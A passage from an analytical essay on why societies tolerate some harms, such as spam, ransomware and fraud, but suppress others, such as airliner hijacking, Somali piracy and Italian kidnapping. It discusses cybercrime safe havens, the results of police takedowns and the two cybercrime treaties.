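Resignation is not total, either. *Data capitalism and the user* (Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, 2020) studied "privacy cynicism" (a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation) in Germany. Its respondents did not consider protecting their privacy entirely futile, according to Grant's summary in *Data Capitalism and the User* (2021). In the 2022 American survey, 46 percent thought trying to protect their privacy made no difference, so a slight majority still saw some point.

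### Anger, patience and political demand

People can give up on protecting their data and still want the government to do it. In a 2022 survey of Americans by Turow and colleagues, 79 percent called it urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, and only 6 percent said it was not at all urgent. Since 74 percent were resigned to the loss of their data, at least 53 percent must have been both resigned and in favor of urgent action, which suggests that they had not truly accepted the loss.

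Gagrčin and colleagues surveyed 2,889 people in six EU countries and found that those who saw more personal harm in data collection were less inclined to want individual control over their data. The researchers read this as a sign of resignation, but these people may instead think privacy settings are the wrong tool for addressing the harm.

Congress passed the TRACED Act against robocalls almost unanimously, which shows that a weary public can still get a law passed. There was no similar vote for a stricter law on spam, which filters had hidden from most people. Relief from a nuisance may therefore reduce demand for new laws more than resignation does, although two cases are too few to establish this.

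Calling an issue urgent also takes little effort, and it doesn't show whether a person would vote on the issue, pay for the remedy or rank it above health care. Carmi and Nakou (2026), in *Data citizenship as literacies to address digital resignation*, asked staff at digital-rights groups what moves people from powerlessness to action. That is a useful start, but campaigners' experience can't replace following resigned people over time to see what they do.

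Some of users' calm about data breaches is real. In 2015, RAND researchers surveyed American adults about letters telling them that a company had lost their data. Only 11 percent of those who had received one stopped dealing with the company, and 77 percent were highly satisfied with how it had responded. A single survey can't demonstrate the "breach fatigue" that commentators often describe, because that would require asking the same people again after their third or tenth letter. Recipients may be calm because most of them never learn of any loss that resulted from the breach.

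### Why fraud victims stay silent

People who lose money to a scammer rarely react so mildly. In a 2015 study by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, half of 600 self-described victims of financial fraud reported severe stress, 35 percent reported depression, and nearly half blamed themselves. People who were badly hurt may have been more willing to take part, so the shares among all fraud victims could be lower.

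Other people also blame the victims. The criminologist Cassandra Cross interviewed 85 older people in Queensland, Australia, who had received fraudulent emails. They commonly described those who lost money as greedy or gullible, and some who had lost money themselves talked the same way. Jokes about victims reinforced the stigma and made it harder for victims to tell anyone.

Unlike most burglary victims, fraud victims have usually let the criminal in themselves, by making the transfer or giving out the password, and they have to admit this to a bank, the police or a spouse. Shame is therefore probably one reason so few people report cybercrime to the police, along with the expectation that reporting will achieve nothing. Officials could be badly wrong if they take low reporting as a sign that people don't much mind.

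Victims' silence also affects people who have not been victims. Many of the people NIST interviewed doubted that anybody would attack them, partly because they knew of no one who had been hacked. Some probably knew a victim who had never told them.

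## States that shelter cybercriminals

Victims who expect nothing to come of a police report are often right. Even when investigators identify the attacker, he may live in a country that will not arrest him. In May 2024 the British police named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the administrator of the LockBit ransomware group. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* announced sanctions against him and an American reward of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. But Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens.

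A safe haven is a state that neither prosecutes nor extradites offenders whose victims are abroad. Germany and France generally don't extradite their own citizens to countries outside the European Union, but they aren't safe havens, because they can try those citizens at home.

### Russia's unwritten rule

Russian-speaking ransomware gangs usually forbid attacks on Russia and the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Their software often enforces the rule by checking the computer's language settings or installed keyboards when it starts. If it finds Russian or certain other languages of the region, it shuts down without locking anything. DarkSide, the ransomware behind the 2021 attack that closed a major American fuel pipeline, worked this way.

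Recorded Future's 2025 report *Dark Covenant 3.0* found that gangs had extended the ban to the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The rule is therefore well documented. Russian officials' support for it is an inference, though a criminal who feared only the local police would have good reason to obey.

It is harder to establish how closely officials work with criminals. Some of the best evidence is a 2017 American indictment that charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and paying two hackers who broke into Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, who lived in Canada, pleaded guilty and received five years in prison. The other three defendants never faced an American court, so the case against them has never gone to trial.

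Much of the evidence of state ties to ransomware gangs comes from leaked chats. Recorded Future's first *Dark Covenant* report, published in 2021, described "spoken and unspoken agreements" between officials and criminals. The 2025 report cites a Conti gang member who said his contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service wanted material on COVID-19. He may have been their informant, or he may have been bribing them. The claim that Conti's leader had links to the FSB comes partly from a remark by another criminal, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate how well protected their associates are.

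Recorded Future also treats the absence of serious punishment as a sign of official tolerance. This is weak evidence on its own, since American police arrest few cybercriminals too. Russia's inaction against named suspects is stronger evidence. In May 2025 German police publicly identified four members of Trickbot, a gang closely tied to Conti, and by that September Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against them.

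Russia does sometimes act against cybercriminals. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the systems of Cryptex and two related money-laundering services. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. Recorded Future concludes that Russia will give up launderers, who are of little use to its spies, while it protects gangs that can supply intelligence. That explanation fits the facts, but so would a dispute between agencies, which Recorded Future also considers possible. It calls such events "indicators, not dispositive proof".

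### The REvil arrests and the prisoner exchange

In January 2022 the FSB detained 14 suspected members of REvil, then one of the best-known ransomware gangs. It acted at the request of the United States and on American information, according to *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024). The arrests probably prevented few attacks, because REvil had named its last victim in October 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks after the raids and does not seem to have extradited any of the suspects. Jones (2025) suggests this may be because talks with the United States failed.

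Eight of the men faced charges. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison, SecurityWeek reported. In 2025 a court convicted the others of crimes mainly against Americans, sentenced them to five years and released them for time served, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. They had been in custody for almost three and a half years, which amounts to roughly the full sentence because Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony. Recorded Future describes the REvil sentences as suspended, which does not match these reports.

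Still, an American court would probably have been harsher. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil, travelled to Poland in 2021. Polish authorities arrested him at the border and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison.

Even Russian cybercriminals who are imprisoned in the West may get home early. In August 2024 Russia released 16 prisoners, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, in exchange for eight held by Western countries. One of the eight was Roman Seleznev, who had been serving 27 years for crimes that included running markets for stolen card data, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Another was Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded shares using hacked company reports. Russia's main aim was probably to recover an assassin from a German prison, so the exchange is not good evidence that Russia values hackers,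 but other Russian offenders can now hope to be exchanged too.

### North Korea's thieves and Southeast Asia's compounds

North Korea's government employs the thieves. Chainalysis estimates that they stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about $1.5 billion of it in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. They broke into a developer's computer at the company that made Bybit's transfer software, then altered the page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff saw a routine transaction, but what they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

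The kind of diplomatic pressure that preceded the REvil arrests has little chance of working on North Korea, because the government would have to give up its own income. Yet even North Korea relies on some people whom foreign police can arrest. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept dozens of company laptops in her home so that North Koreans could pose as remote workers in the United States.

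The scam compounds of Southeast Asia depend on a looser kind of protection. They are guarded sites, many in Cambodia and Myanmar, where workers defraud people around the world through fake romances and investments. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing 120,000 people to work in Myanmar's compounds and 100,000 in Cambodia's. Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, armed groups allied with the army controlled the land and profited from the compounds. American prosecutors accused Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group conglomerate, of bribing officials to protect compounds in Cambodia. His company denied wrongdoing.

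That protection weakened when powerful neighbours stopped tolerating it. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet service to several border areas of Myanmar, and local militias released about 7,000 people. In October Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds. The same month, the United States moved to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion that it said belonged to Chen. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. That month China executed 11 members of a family that had run compounds in northern Myanmar.

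These crackdowns are substantive, but nobody has shown that they reduced fraud worldwide. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had already warned in April 2025 that operators were spreading to Africa, Latin America and the Pacific in response to pressure in Asia.

### What takedowns achieve

If police can't arrest offenders, they can still seize their servers, websites and money. The measured effects vary widely:

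| Target and date | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet botnet, January 2021 | Went offline | Returned after about 10 months |
| 49 domains selling DDoS attacks, December 2022 | Such attacks fell 20–40% worldwide | About six weeks at most |
| 13 more of these domains, May 2023 | Little change in attacks | All the sites returned, typically within two days |
| Qakbot botnet, August 2023 | Went offline | Returned after about four months |
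| LockBit ransomware, February 2024 | Monthly attacks in Britain fell 73% | Still weakened in early 2025 |

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figures on DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Police redirected visitors from the seized domains to a warning page run by the researchers, who compared these visits with millions of attack records. More than half the sites in the first wave reopened at a new address, typically within a day. The reopened sites lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, but total attacks soon recovered. If every operation cut attacks for six weeks, police would need almost nine operations a year to keep attacks down, and the second wave suggests that the effect may fade with repetition.

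The LockBit operation did more lasting damage. Police seized 34 of the gang's servers and exposed its broken promises to victims who had paid. By May 2024, the gang's active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69, according to the National Crime Agency. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites a Chainalysis figure showing that the gang's revenue fell by almost 80 percent. The gang nevertheless kept operating.

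*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, analyses a database leaked from LockBit's new system in May 2025. It reports that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54 percent before the operation to 11.5 percent afterwards. These percentages seem to measure different things. The police figures imply that 80 of the 148 affiliates who built attacks ever received a ransom, which is 54 percent of affiliates, not of victims. The later figure matches 18 payments from 156 attacks prepared against companies. The leak is still good evidence that LockBit was struggling, since 18 ransoms in more than four months is very few for a gang that had been among the world's largest. But it covers only a "lite" system that affiliates could join for $777, and more skilled affiliates may have worked elsewhere.

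*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, examined 29 actions against ransomware gangs between 2020 and early 2024. In 12 cases the gang had already stopped or changed its name. After the other 17 actions, gangs stopped seven times, changed their name twice and carried on eight times. Gangs stopped in three of the four cases that combined a takedown with arrests. Some gangs might have stopped anyway, because the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days. The gangs that carried on named fewer victims on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data end less than two weeks after the LockBit takedown.

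Operation Endgame, which Europol announced in May 2024, targets an earlier stage of the attack, mainly loaders, which are programs that infect a computer and then install ransomware or other malware. Recorded Future saw gangs respond by vetting new affiliates more strictly, with some demanding deposits of around $5,000. But gangs had advertised at least 21 new ransomware affiliate programs by September 2025, and the number of attacks they claimed rose sharply that year. The operation may have prevented an even larger rise, but no one has measured this directly.

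*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, recommends judging an intervention's effect on a gang separately from its effect on the whole criminal market. On that basis, police have seriously harmed individual gangs but have done much less damage to ransomware as a business.

Sanctions often come too late. In four of the five cases that Meurs and colleagues studied, the gang had already stopped operating or changed its name. Sanctions also work badly against companies that can change their names. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries, a hosting firm that had become a major source of Russian cyberattacks. Krebs on Security reported that September that the firm had rebranded and moved its assets to related companies.

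Seizing cryptocurrency at least compensates some victims. Maastricht University, which had paid a ransom to the Cl0p gang, eventually got its money back with a large profit because bitcoin had risen, but Cl0p continued its attacks.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw the same core offences, such as hacking and computer fraud, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It had 82 parties by May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped draft the convention but never signed it, because its representatives concluded that one article infringed the country's sovereignty. Russia then proposed its own treaty, which became the UN Convention against Cybercrime after long negotiations and many changes, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for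 a treaty against ‘extremism’* describes.

The UN cybercrime convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By December 4, 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but it had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Russia, North Korea and Cambodia have signed it, but the United States has not.

Under the convention, a country that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors. Those prosecutors can decide that the evidence is too weak, and other governments then have little recourse. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that all three countries that have ratified it (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam) opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International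 Court of Justice. Russia also plans reservations, but their content was still unknown in August 2026.

Critics think the treaty is more likely to help governments pursue their opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and the technology company Cisco objected that it requires broad surveillance without adequate protection for human rights, according to TechRadar's *New UN cybercrime treaty asks countries to share data and extradite suspects*. Members must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time when another country makes a request about a particular user. The Budapest Convention has a similar requirement, but the UN treaty's rules on sharing evidence also cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes peaceful criticism of the government. A state may refuse a request that it believes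 is politically motivated, so a dissident's safety depends on whether the country holding the data refuses.

Russia and China already want to add more crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention through a supplementary protocol, which a UN meeting will discuss in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that Russia's draft includes extremism and public disorder, while China's would outlaw using AI to spread false information intentionally. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence that existing laws leave a gap before they agree to new offences.

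### Offenders within reach

Many offenders live in countries whose police are willing to pursue them, so safe havens can't be the only reason these crimes persist. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. That September prosecutors charged two British teenagers over an attack on London's transport authority. American prosecutors accused one of them of taking part in about 120 break-ins, whose victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. They linked him to Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young English speakers. The ransom negotiator Angelo Martino worked from Florida.

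However, these offenders also benefited from havens. Martino and his partners used ransomware from BlackCat, a Russian-speaking gang that members of Scattered Spider had also worked with. A developer in a haven can supply software to criminals who live elsewhere, so police can arrest one user after another without reaching the developer.

Offenders within reach of the police are also easier to deter. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain that DDoS services were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Many users of these services are teenagers who don't realize they are breaking the law, so a warning would probably do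 less to deter a professional extortionist.

Safe havens therefore make cybercrime harder to suppress, but closing them all would not end it. They are also not necessarily permanent. Cuba stopped being a reliable refuge for airliner hijackers, and Cambodia handed Chen over to China after he had spent years advising Cambodian prime ministers. China has great economic influence over Cambodia, whereas Western governments have no comparable influence over Russia and even less over North Korea.

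## Harms that societies refused to live with

In the late 1960s Cuba sheltered American hijackers much as Russia now shelters ransomware gangs. Nearly everyone who hijacked an American airliner in 1969 was trying to reach Cuba. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* reports that the authorities caught only 15 percent of the 1968 hijackers within a year. Airlines told their pilots to do as hijackers asked. Yet by the mid-1970s hijacking was rare in the United States. Somali piracy and Italian kidnapping also looked permanent for years before they collapsed.

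### Airliner hijacking

According to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), airlines did not want to search passengers for fear of annoying them, and they had enough influence in Washington to block rules they disliked. In 1969 a task force at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore designed a search that most passengers would never notice. Ticket agents compared each passenger's behavior with a short checklist, which included unusual ways of paying and a lack of concern about luggage. Only passengers who matched it had to walk through a metal detector. In a trial at nine airports, the checklist picked out 1,268 of 226,000 passengers, and 24 of them were arrested on weapons or drugs charges.

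Hijackings dropped to about one a month in early 1970, but the screening system relied on busy ticket agents. That June, Arthur Barkley, a former truck driver with a grievance over a $471.78 tax bill, boarded a TWA flight in Phoenix with a pistol and a can of gasoline. The metal detector was broken, and the agents barely glanced at passengers. Barkley demanded $100 million, and TWA tried to placate him with $100,750. FBI agents stormed the plane, but the publicity encouraged imitators.

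After Palestinian militants seized several airliners in September 1970, President Nixon announced a force of armed sky marshals. The government planned to hire 4,000 and fund them with a small tax on tickets. The airlines objected that most passengers would be paying for guards on other people's flights. The tax failed in the Senate, and the force shrank to about 1,200. Even 4,000 marshals could have covered only a tiny share of the 5.1 million flights that year. Meanwhile, Lloyd's of London began selling American travellers hijacking insurance for $75 a flight. Hijacking already showed two signs of normalization, since pilots had standing orders to comply and insurers were pricing the risk.

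Two violent hijackings in late 1972 led the airlines to stop resisting passenger screening. In October, hijackers bound for Cuba killed a ticket agent, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. In November, according to CFR Education, three men seized Southern Airways Flight 49, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear reactor in Tennessee. Koerner told the radio station KCRW that the airlines gave in because they saw that one such crash could destroy their business. From January 5, 1973, they had to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. On February 15, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers.

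Landes's totals, which include failed attempts, show how sharply hijacking fell:

| Period | American airliners | Per year | Rest of the world | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968–72 | 124 | 24.8 | 174 | 34.8 |
| 1973–76 | 11 | 2.8 | 56 | 14.0 |

The two measures came six weeks apart, so these totals don't show how much each contributed. But the Cuban agreement probably explains only a small part of the drop, because the share of hijackers heading for Cuba had already fallen from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972. Some earlier hijackers had come home voluntarily with discouraging accounts of how Cuba treated them. By 1972 many hijackers wanted money rather than passage to Cuba. Eighteen people demanded a ransom and a parachute, and only the first, the man known as D. B. Cooper, got away.

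Landes also tested whether hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have passed anyway, using hijackings abroad as a measure of the fad's strength. He estimated that half as many foreign hijackings in 1968–72 would have been accompanied by about 20 fewer American ones, while catching 80 percent of hijackers instead of 45 percent would have prevented about 70 American hijackings. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a rational choice model*, also found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints.

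Hijackings outside the United States also fell, by 60 percent a year on average, compared with 89 percent for American airliners. Some of the American decline might well have happened without universal screening, although other countries were tightening security too.

The airlines and the government fought over the cost of screening and finally compromised. Passengers gave up time and some privacy. A few years earlier, the airlines had assumed that passengers would not accept this.

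### Somali piracy

Shipowners at first treated Somali pirates as the airlines had treated hijackers. Specialists negotiated the ransoms, and insurers commonly covered them. Pirates collected more than $400 million between 2005 and 2012, according to World Bank estimates cited in The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped*. The Bank put the cost to the world economy at $18 billion a year. That is about 360 times the pirates' average annual income from ransoms, though they earned more in the peak years. The ratio is even higher than Rao and Reiley's for spam.

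Somali piracy collapsed after 2010, although many experts had thought it would end only when Somalia had a working state, which nobody was willing to build. Pirates captured 47 vessels in 2010, 25 in 2011 and five in 2012, according to Ronalds-Hannon's *Behind the Demise of Somali Pirates*. Over the next eleven years they hijacked only two.

Governments and shipowners had tried three main remedies since 2009: sending navies to patrol a recommended shipping corridor, prosecuting captured pirates, and protecting ships with physical barriers and armed guards. Townsley's *Preventing Piracy off Somalia* describes a study that compared attack trends before and after each remedy, using records from 2006 to 2014 and allowing for monsoons and the volume of shipping. Naval patrols reduced attacks around the corridor but pushed pirates out into the Indian Ocean. Protecting individual ships had a lasting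 effect, presumably because the protection travelled with the ship. The study found no effect from prosecutions.

The remedies overlapped, so guards may have worked better because warships were nearby. Still, *Fighting Maritime Piracy*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that pirates had not taken any ship with armed guards aboard. It puts the price of a four-man team at $45,000.

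Shipowners paid for the guards, taxpayers for the warships, and foreign donors for prisons in Somalia, though each had a reason to leave the expense to others. A scholar of military strategy argues in The Conversation that they cooperated because the pirates had attacked ships belonging to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and every major shipping company. Somali authorities also let foreign forces pursue pirates in their waters and on land. Ransomware gangs attack just as widely, but Russia has never given foreign police similar access.

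Conditions on land hardly improved, and Bueger, a researcher on maritime security, warned that many of the causes of piracy remained. Piracy returned in 2026, with at least 15 attacks by late August, compared with five in all of 2025, according to AFP's *Piracy attacks off Somalia surge in 2026* (2026). That is the most since 2013, though far below the total of about 200 a year between 2009 and 2011. Two of the hijacked ships had no armed guards, according to ISS, an African security think tank.

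Ransoms seem to have returned too. Pirates freed the cargo ship Sward and its crew of 17 in September after holding them for several months, and security sources said somebody had paid, according to allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026). Other ships escaped without a reported payment. Police from the Somali region of Puntland say they freed the tanker Honour 25 after more than five months in captivity, according to The Maritime Executive's *Somali Forces Free Second Tanker Held by Pirates for Five Months*. In late November six armed pirates boarded a containership in the Gulf of Aden but soon abandoned it, Schuler (2026) reports in *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe*.

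Worldwide, piracy and armed robbery at sea fell to their lowest mid-year level since 1992, according to the ICC's *Maritime piracy incidents fall to lowest since 1992, but risk remains* (2026). The ICC, an international business group, still wants navies to keep a strong presence off Somalia. Piracy, like a disease under what the CDC calls "control", stays low only with continued effort.

### Kidnapping in Italy

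Criminals in Italy kidnapped 511 people for ransom between 1974 and 1984, an average of 46 a year. The average fell to 10 a year over the next decade, and then the crime largely disappeared. These figures come from *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, whose members carried out most of the abductions.

In March 1991 Italy's parliament made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close family, which individual magistrates had previously decided case by case. The law also restricted kidnap insurance. The reasoning was the same as for a ban on ransomware payments. A few years later, The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reported that official figures seemed to show the law had worked.

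Most of the decline came before the law, which suggests that the law was not the main cause. Recorded Future's *What is Old is New Again* concludes that the law may have sped up the decline but that the numbers are too small to tell. Barbieri and Mete also consider the law a weak explanation. They emphasize politics, especially the case of Cesare Casella, whom kidnappers held for 743 days from January 1988. His mother appeared in chains in the main square of a Calabrian town, television covered the case intensively, and the governing parties began to fear for their votes. The state became much harsher. Armed officers killed all four members of a gang at Luino before they could carry out a planned abduction, and convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges unless they cooperated.

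This account has the same problem with timing, because kidnapping had already fallen steeply before the Casella case. Public anger can explain only the last stage of the decline. Better police work and the profits of the drug trade are plausible reasons for the earlier fall, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The freeze did not stop every payment. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They still collected five billion lire, half their demand, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that the state continued to fund some ransoms secretly.

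The Strategist's *To pay or not to pay* says that families stopped telling the police. If so, the official figures exaggerate the decline. A family would find it hard to hide a well-known businessman's absence for months, but it could easily keep quiet about a one-day abduction. Short abductions may also have become more common. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 Sardinian kidnappings whose victims survived. After 1991 the cases split into very short ones, which ended before the authorities could freeze any assets, and very long ones, in which families probably struggled to raise the money. This is weak evidence, because only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law.

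Harsher punishment can also endanger hostages. If kidnapping carries nearly the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper risks little more by killing the only witness. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that more kidnappings ended in death after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, and that the trend reversed when the country later raised the penalty for murder.

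The asset freeze put the immediate burden of protecting future victims on hostages and their families. Colombia tried a similar approach in 1993 by banning ransom payments, but its high court soon struck down the ban because it violated the families' right to privacy.

### Kidnap insurers and the price of a hostage

While Italy tried to stop ransom payments, specialist insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London, tried to keep them low. When one insurer overpays, every insurer loses. If one pays $1 million to get an executive home by the weekend, the next gang will hold out for $1 million too, even if its hostage's employer uses a different insurer.

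Kidnap insurance dates from the 1930s and once had problems much like those of cyber insurance. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares the two, drawing on a workshop with 25 underwriters, brokers, negotiators and other specialists. Kidnap insurers make clients take precautions, which reduces the number of abductions. They take control of negotiations so that a frightened family or employer doesn't rush to pay. They also reward good negotiating practice and avoid competing on terms that would destabilize the market. Kidnappers have a reason to keep hostages unharmed because they can then expect a ransom.

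The comparison found no such discipline in cyber insurance. But the participants did not think kidnap negotiators' methods would transfer directly to ransomware. One difference is that a data thief can keep a copy of what he sells back.

Kidnap insurers try to make kidnapping less frequent, less violent and more predictable, but they do not try to abolish it. This approach is containment, and in some ways a highly organized form of normalization, with experts who know how much ransom is usually paid. It may also save lives that a ban would put at risk. But most of the evidence comes from people who work in the industry, and nobody knows how many kidnappings there would be without the insurance.

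### Child sexual abuse material

Hardly anyone would accept handling child sexual abuse material (images and videos of the sexual abuse of children) through insurance or a legal opt-out, as societies do with ransomware and spam. American law requires online companies to report it whenever they become aware of it. But a society can refuse to tolerate a harm without managing to suppress it, and this material remains common. In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, received 21.3 million reports of suspected online child exploitation, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The companies' reports contained 61.8 million files, most of them suspected abuse material.

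Companies find much of this material by hash matching. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times, then turn it into a short code, called a hash, that identifies it. A company computes hashes for files on its service and compares them with NCMEC's list, which held 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. This method finds known files without anyone looking at them again, but it cannot detect new images.

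Using the list is voluntary. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but only 78 use its hashes. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports in 2025. Some companies that don't use the hashes may run their own searches, and some probably have little to find, but a company that doesn't search will seldom have anything to report.

This also makes it impossible to tell from the reports whether the crime is growing. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that the figures measure only the level of reporting. Reports of child sex trafficking, for instance, rose by 323 percent in 2025, largely because a 2024 law had required companies to report it. The number of different files is more informative. Companies reported 13.9 million unique images and 7.3 million unique videos in 2025, which is a huge number even if some turn out not to be illegal.

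Removing one copy leaves all the others in circulation. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Companies take an average of 2.6 days to remove material after NCMEC asks them to, which is long enough for people to copy it elsewhere. Offenders are also spread around the world, and 77 percent of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

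AI also produces images that are not yet on any list. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Some offenders alter pictures of real victims, which harms those children again and can produce a file that no longer matches the original's hash.

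## What separates tolerated harms from refused ones

Societies refuse to tolerate child sexual abuse material, although they have not managed to suppress it. They tolerate card fraud. They tolerated airliner hijacking for several years before refusing to accept it any longer. Research on risk perception and political organization suggests some reasons for these differences, although neither body of research was designed to explain crime.

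### Voluntary risk and dread

Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), tried to infer from accident records how much risk people accept. He reasoned that society had found an acceptable balance between benefit and risk by trial and error, so past death rates would reveal its preferences. His figures suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. They also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

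In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got different curves. Risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve rested on only three usable points. The curves cross, so no fixed ratio separates them. People who cited Starr often left out his caveats.

Even if the ratio were right, it could not distinguish the tolerated harms from the refused ones here, because nobody chooses to receive spam, lose files to ransomware or be on a hijacked plane.

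In a 1978 study, psychologists including Paul Slovic asked people directly about risks. That study and Slovic's 1987 article placed risks on two scales, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high for risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online and found nearly the same ranking of 30 activities and technologies.

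Dread fits kidnapping much better than spam. But it is a partly circular explanation of tolerance, because it is measured in part by asking people whether they have "learned to live with" the risk. None of the 30 items they rated was a crime. Dread can also change quickly. Airlines treated hijackings to Cuba as a nuisance until hijackers threatened to crash a plane into a nuclear reactor.

### Why widely shared losses attract little protest

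Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explains why large groups often fail to defend their members' shared interests. Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $74 per adult. Someone who gave $74 to a campaign against spam would barely affect the result, and would benefit just as much if other people paid instead. Olson therefore expects large groups to stay unorganized unless something compels members to contribute or rewards them individually for it.

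In a small group, one member may gain enough from a remedy to justify paying its whole cost. Microsoft, for example, had enough at stake to pay for test purchases of counterfeit software. But small groups can also organize against a remedy, as the airlines did against passenger screening. Whether a harm is tolerated therefore depends partly on who would pay to prevent it, as well as who suffers from it.

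Robocalls fit Olson's theory poorly, because they annoy a huge, unorganized group, yet Congress passed the TRACED Act almost unanimously. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson discussed the economist Richard Wagner's suggestion that politicians who want votes may help even a group with no lobby. But the Act did not make phone companies, a much smaller group, generally liable for victims' losses.

### Nine harms compared

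Theories and case histories suggest eight factors that might separate the harms a society lives with from those it ends. The entries below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably dispute several. "Organized losers" are parties that bear much of the loss and can act together. "Cost of prevention" means the burden on legitimate users.

| Harm | Outcome | Visible victims | Deaths | Organized losers | Usable chokepoint | Party to hold liable | Offenders within reach | Cost of prevention | Private containment |
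|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Contained | No | No | Few | Banks, for some goods | Some advertisers | Few | Moderate | Good |
| Robocalls | Persist | Few | No | No | Weak | Phone companies | Few | Moderate | Partial |
| Ransomware | Persists | Some | Few | Insurers | Weak | Unclear | Few | High | Partial |
| Payment fraud | Persists | Few | Few | Banks | Partial | Banks | Some | High | Partial |
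| US road deaths | Falling slowly | Some | Many | No | No | Drivers, carmakers | Yes | High | Partial |
| US hijacking | Suppressed | Yes | Few | Airlines | Airport gates | Airlines | Partly | Low | Poor |
| Somali piracy | Suppressed, partly returned | Some | Few | Shipowners | No | Shipowners | Partly | Low | Good |
| Italian kidnapping | Nearly ended | Yes | Some | Few | Weak | Unclear | Yes | High | Poor |
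| Child sexual abuse material | Refused but widespread | No | Few | No | Large platforms | Platforms | Some | Low for known files | Partial |

### Why deaths do not settle the matter

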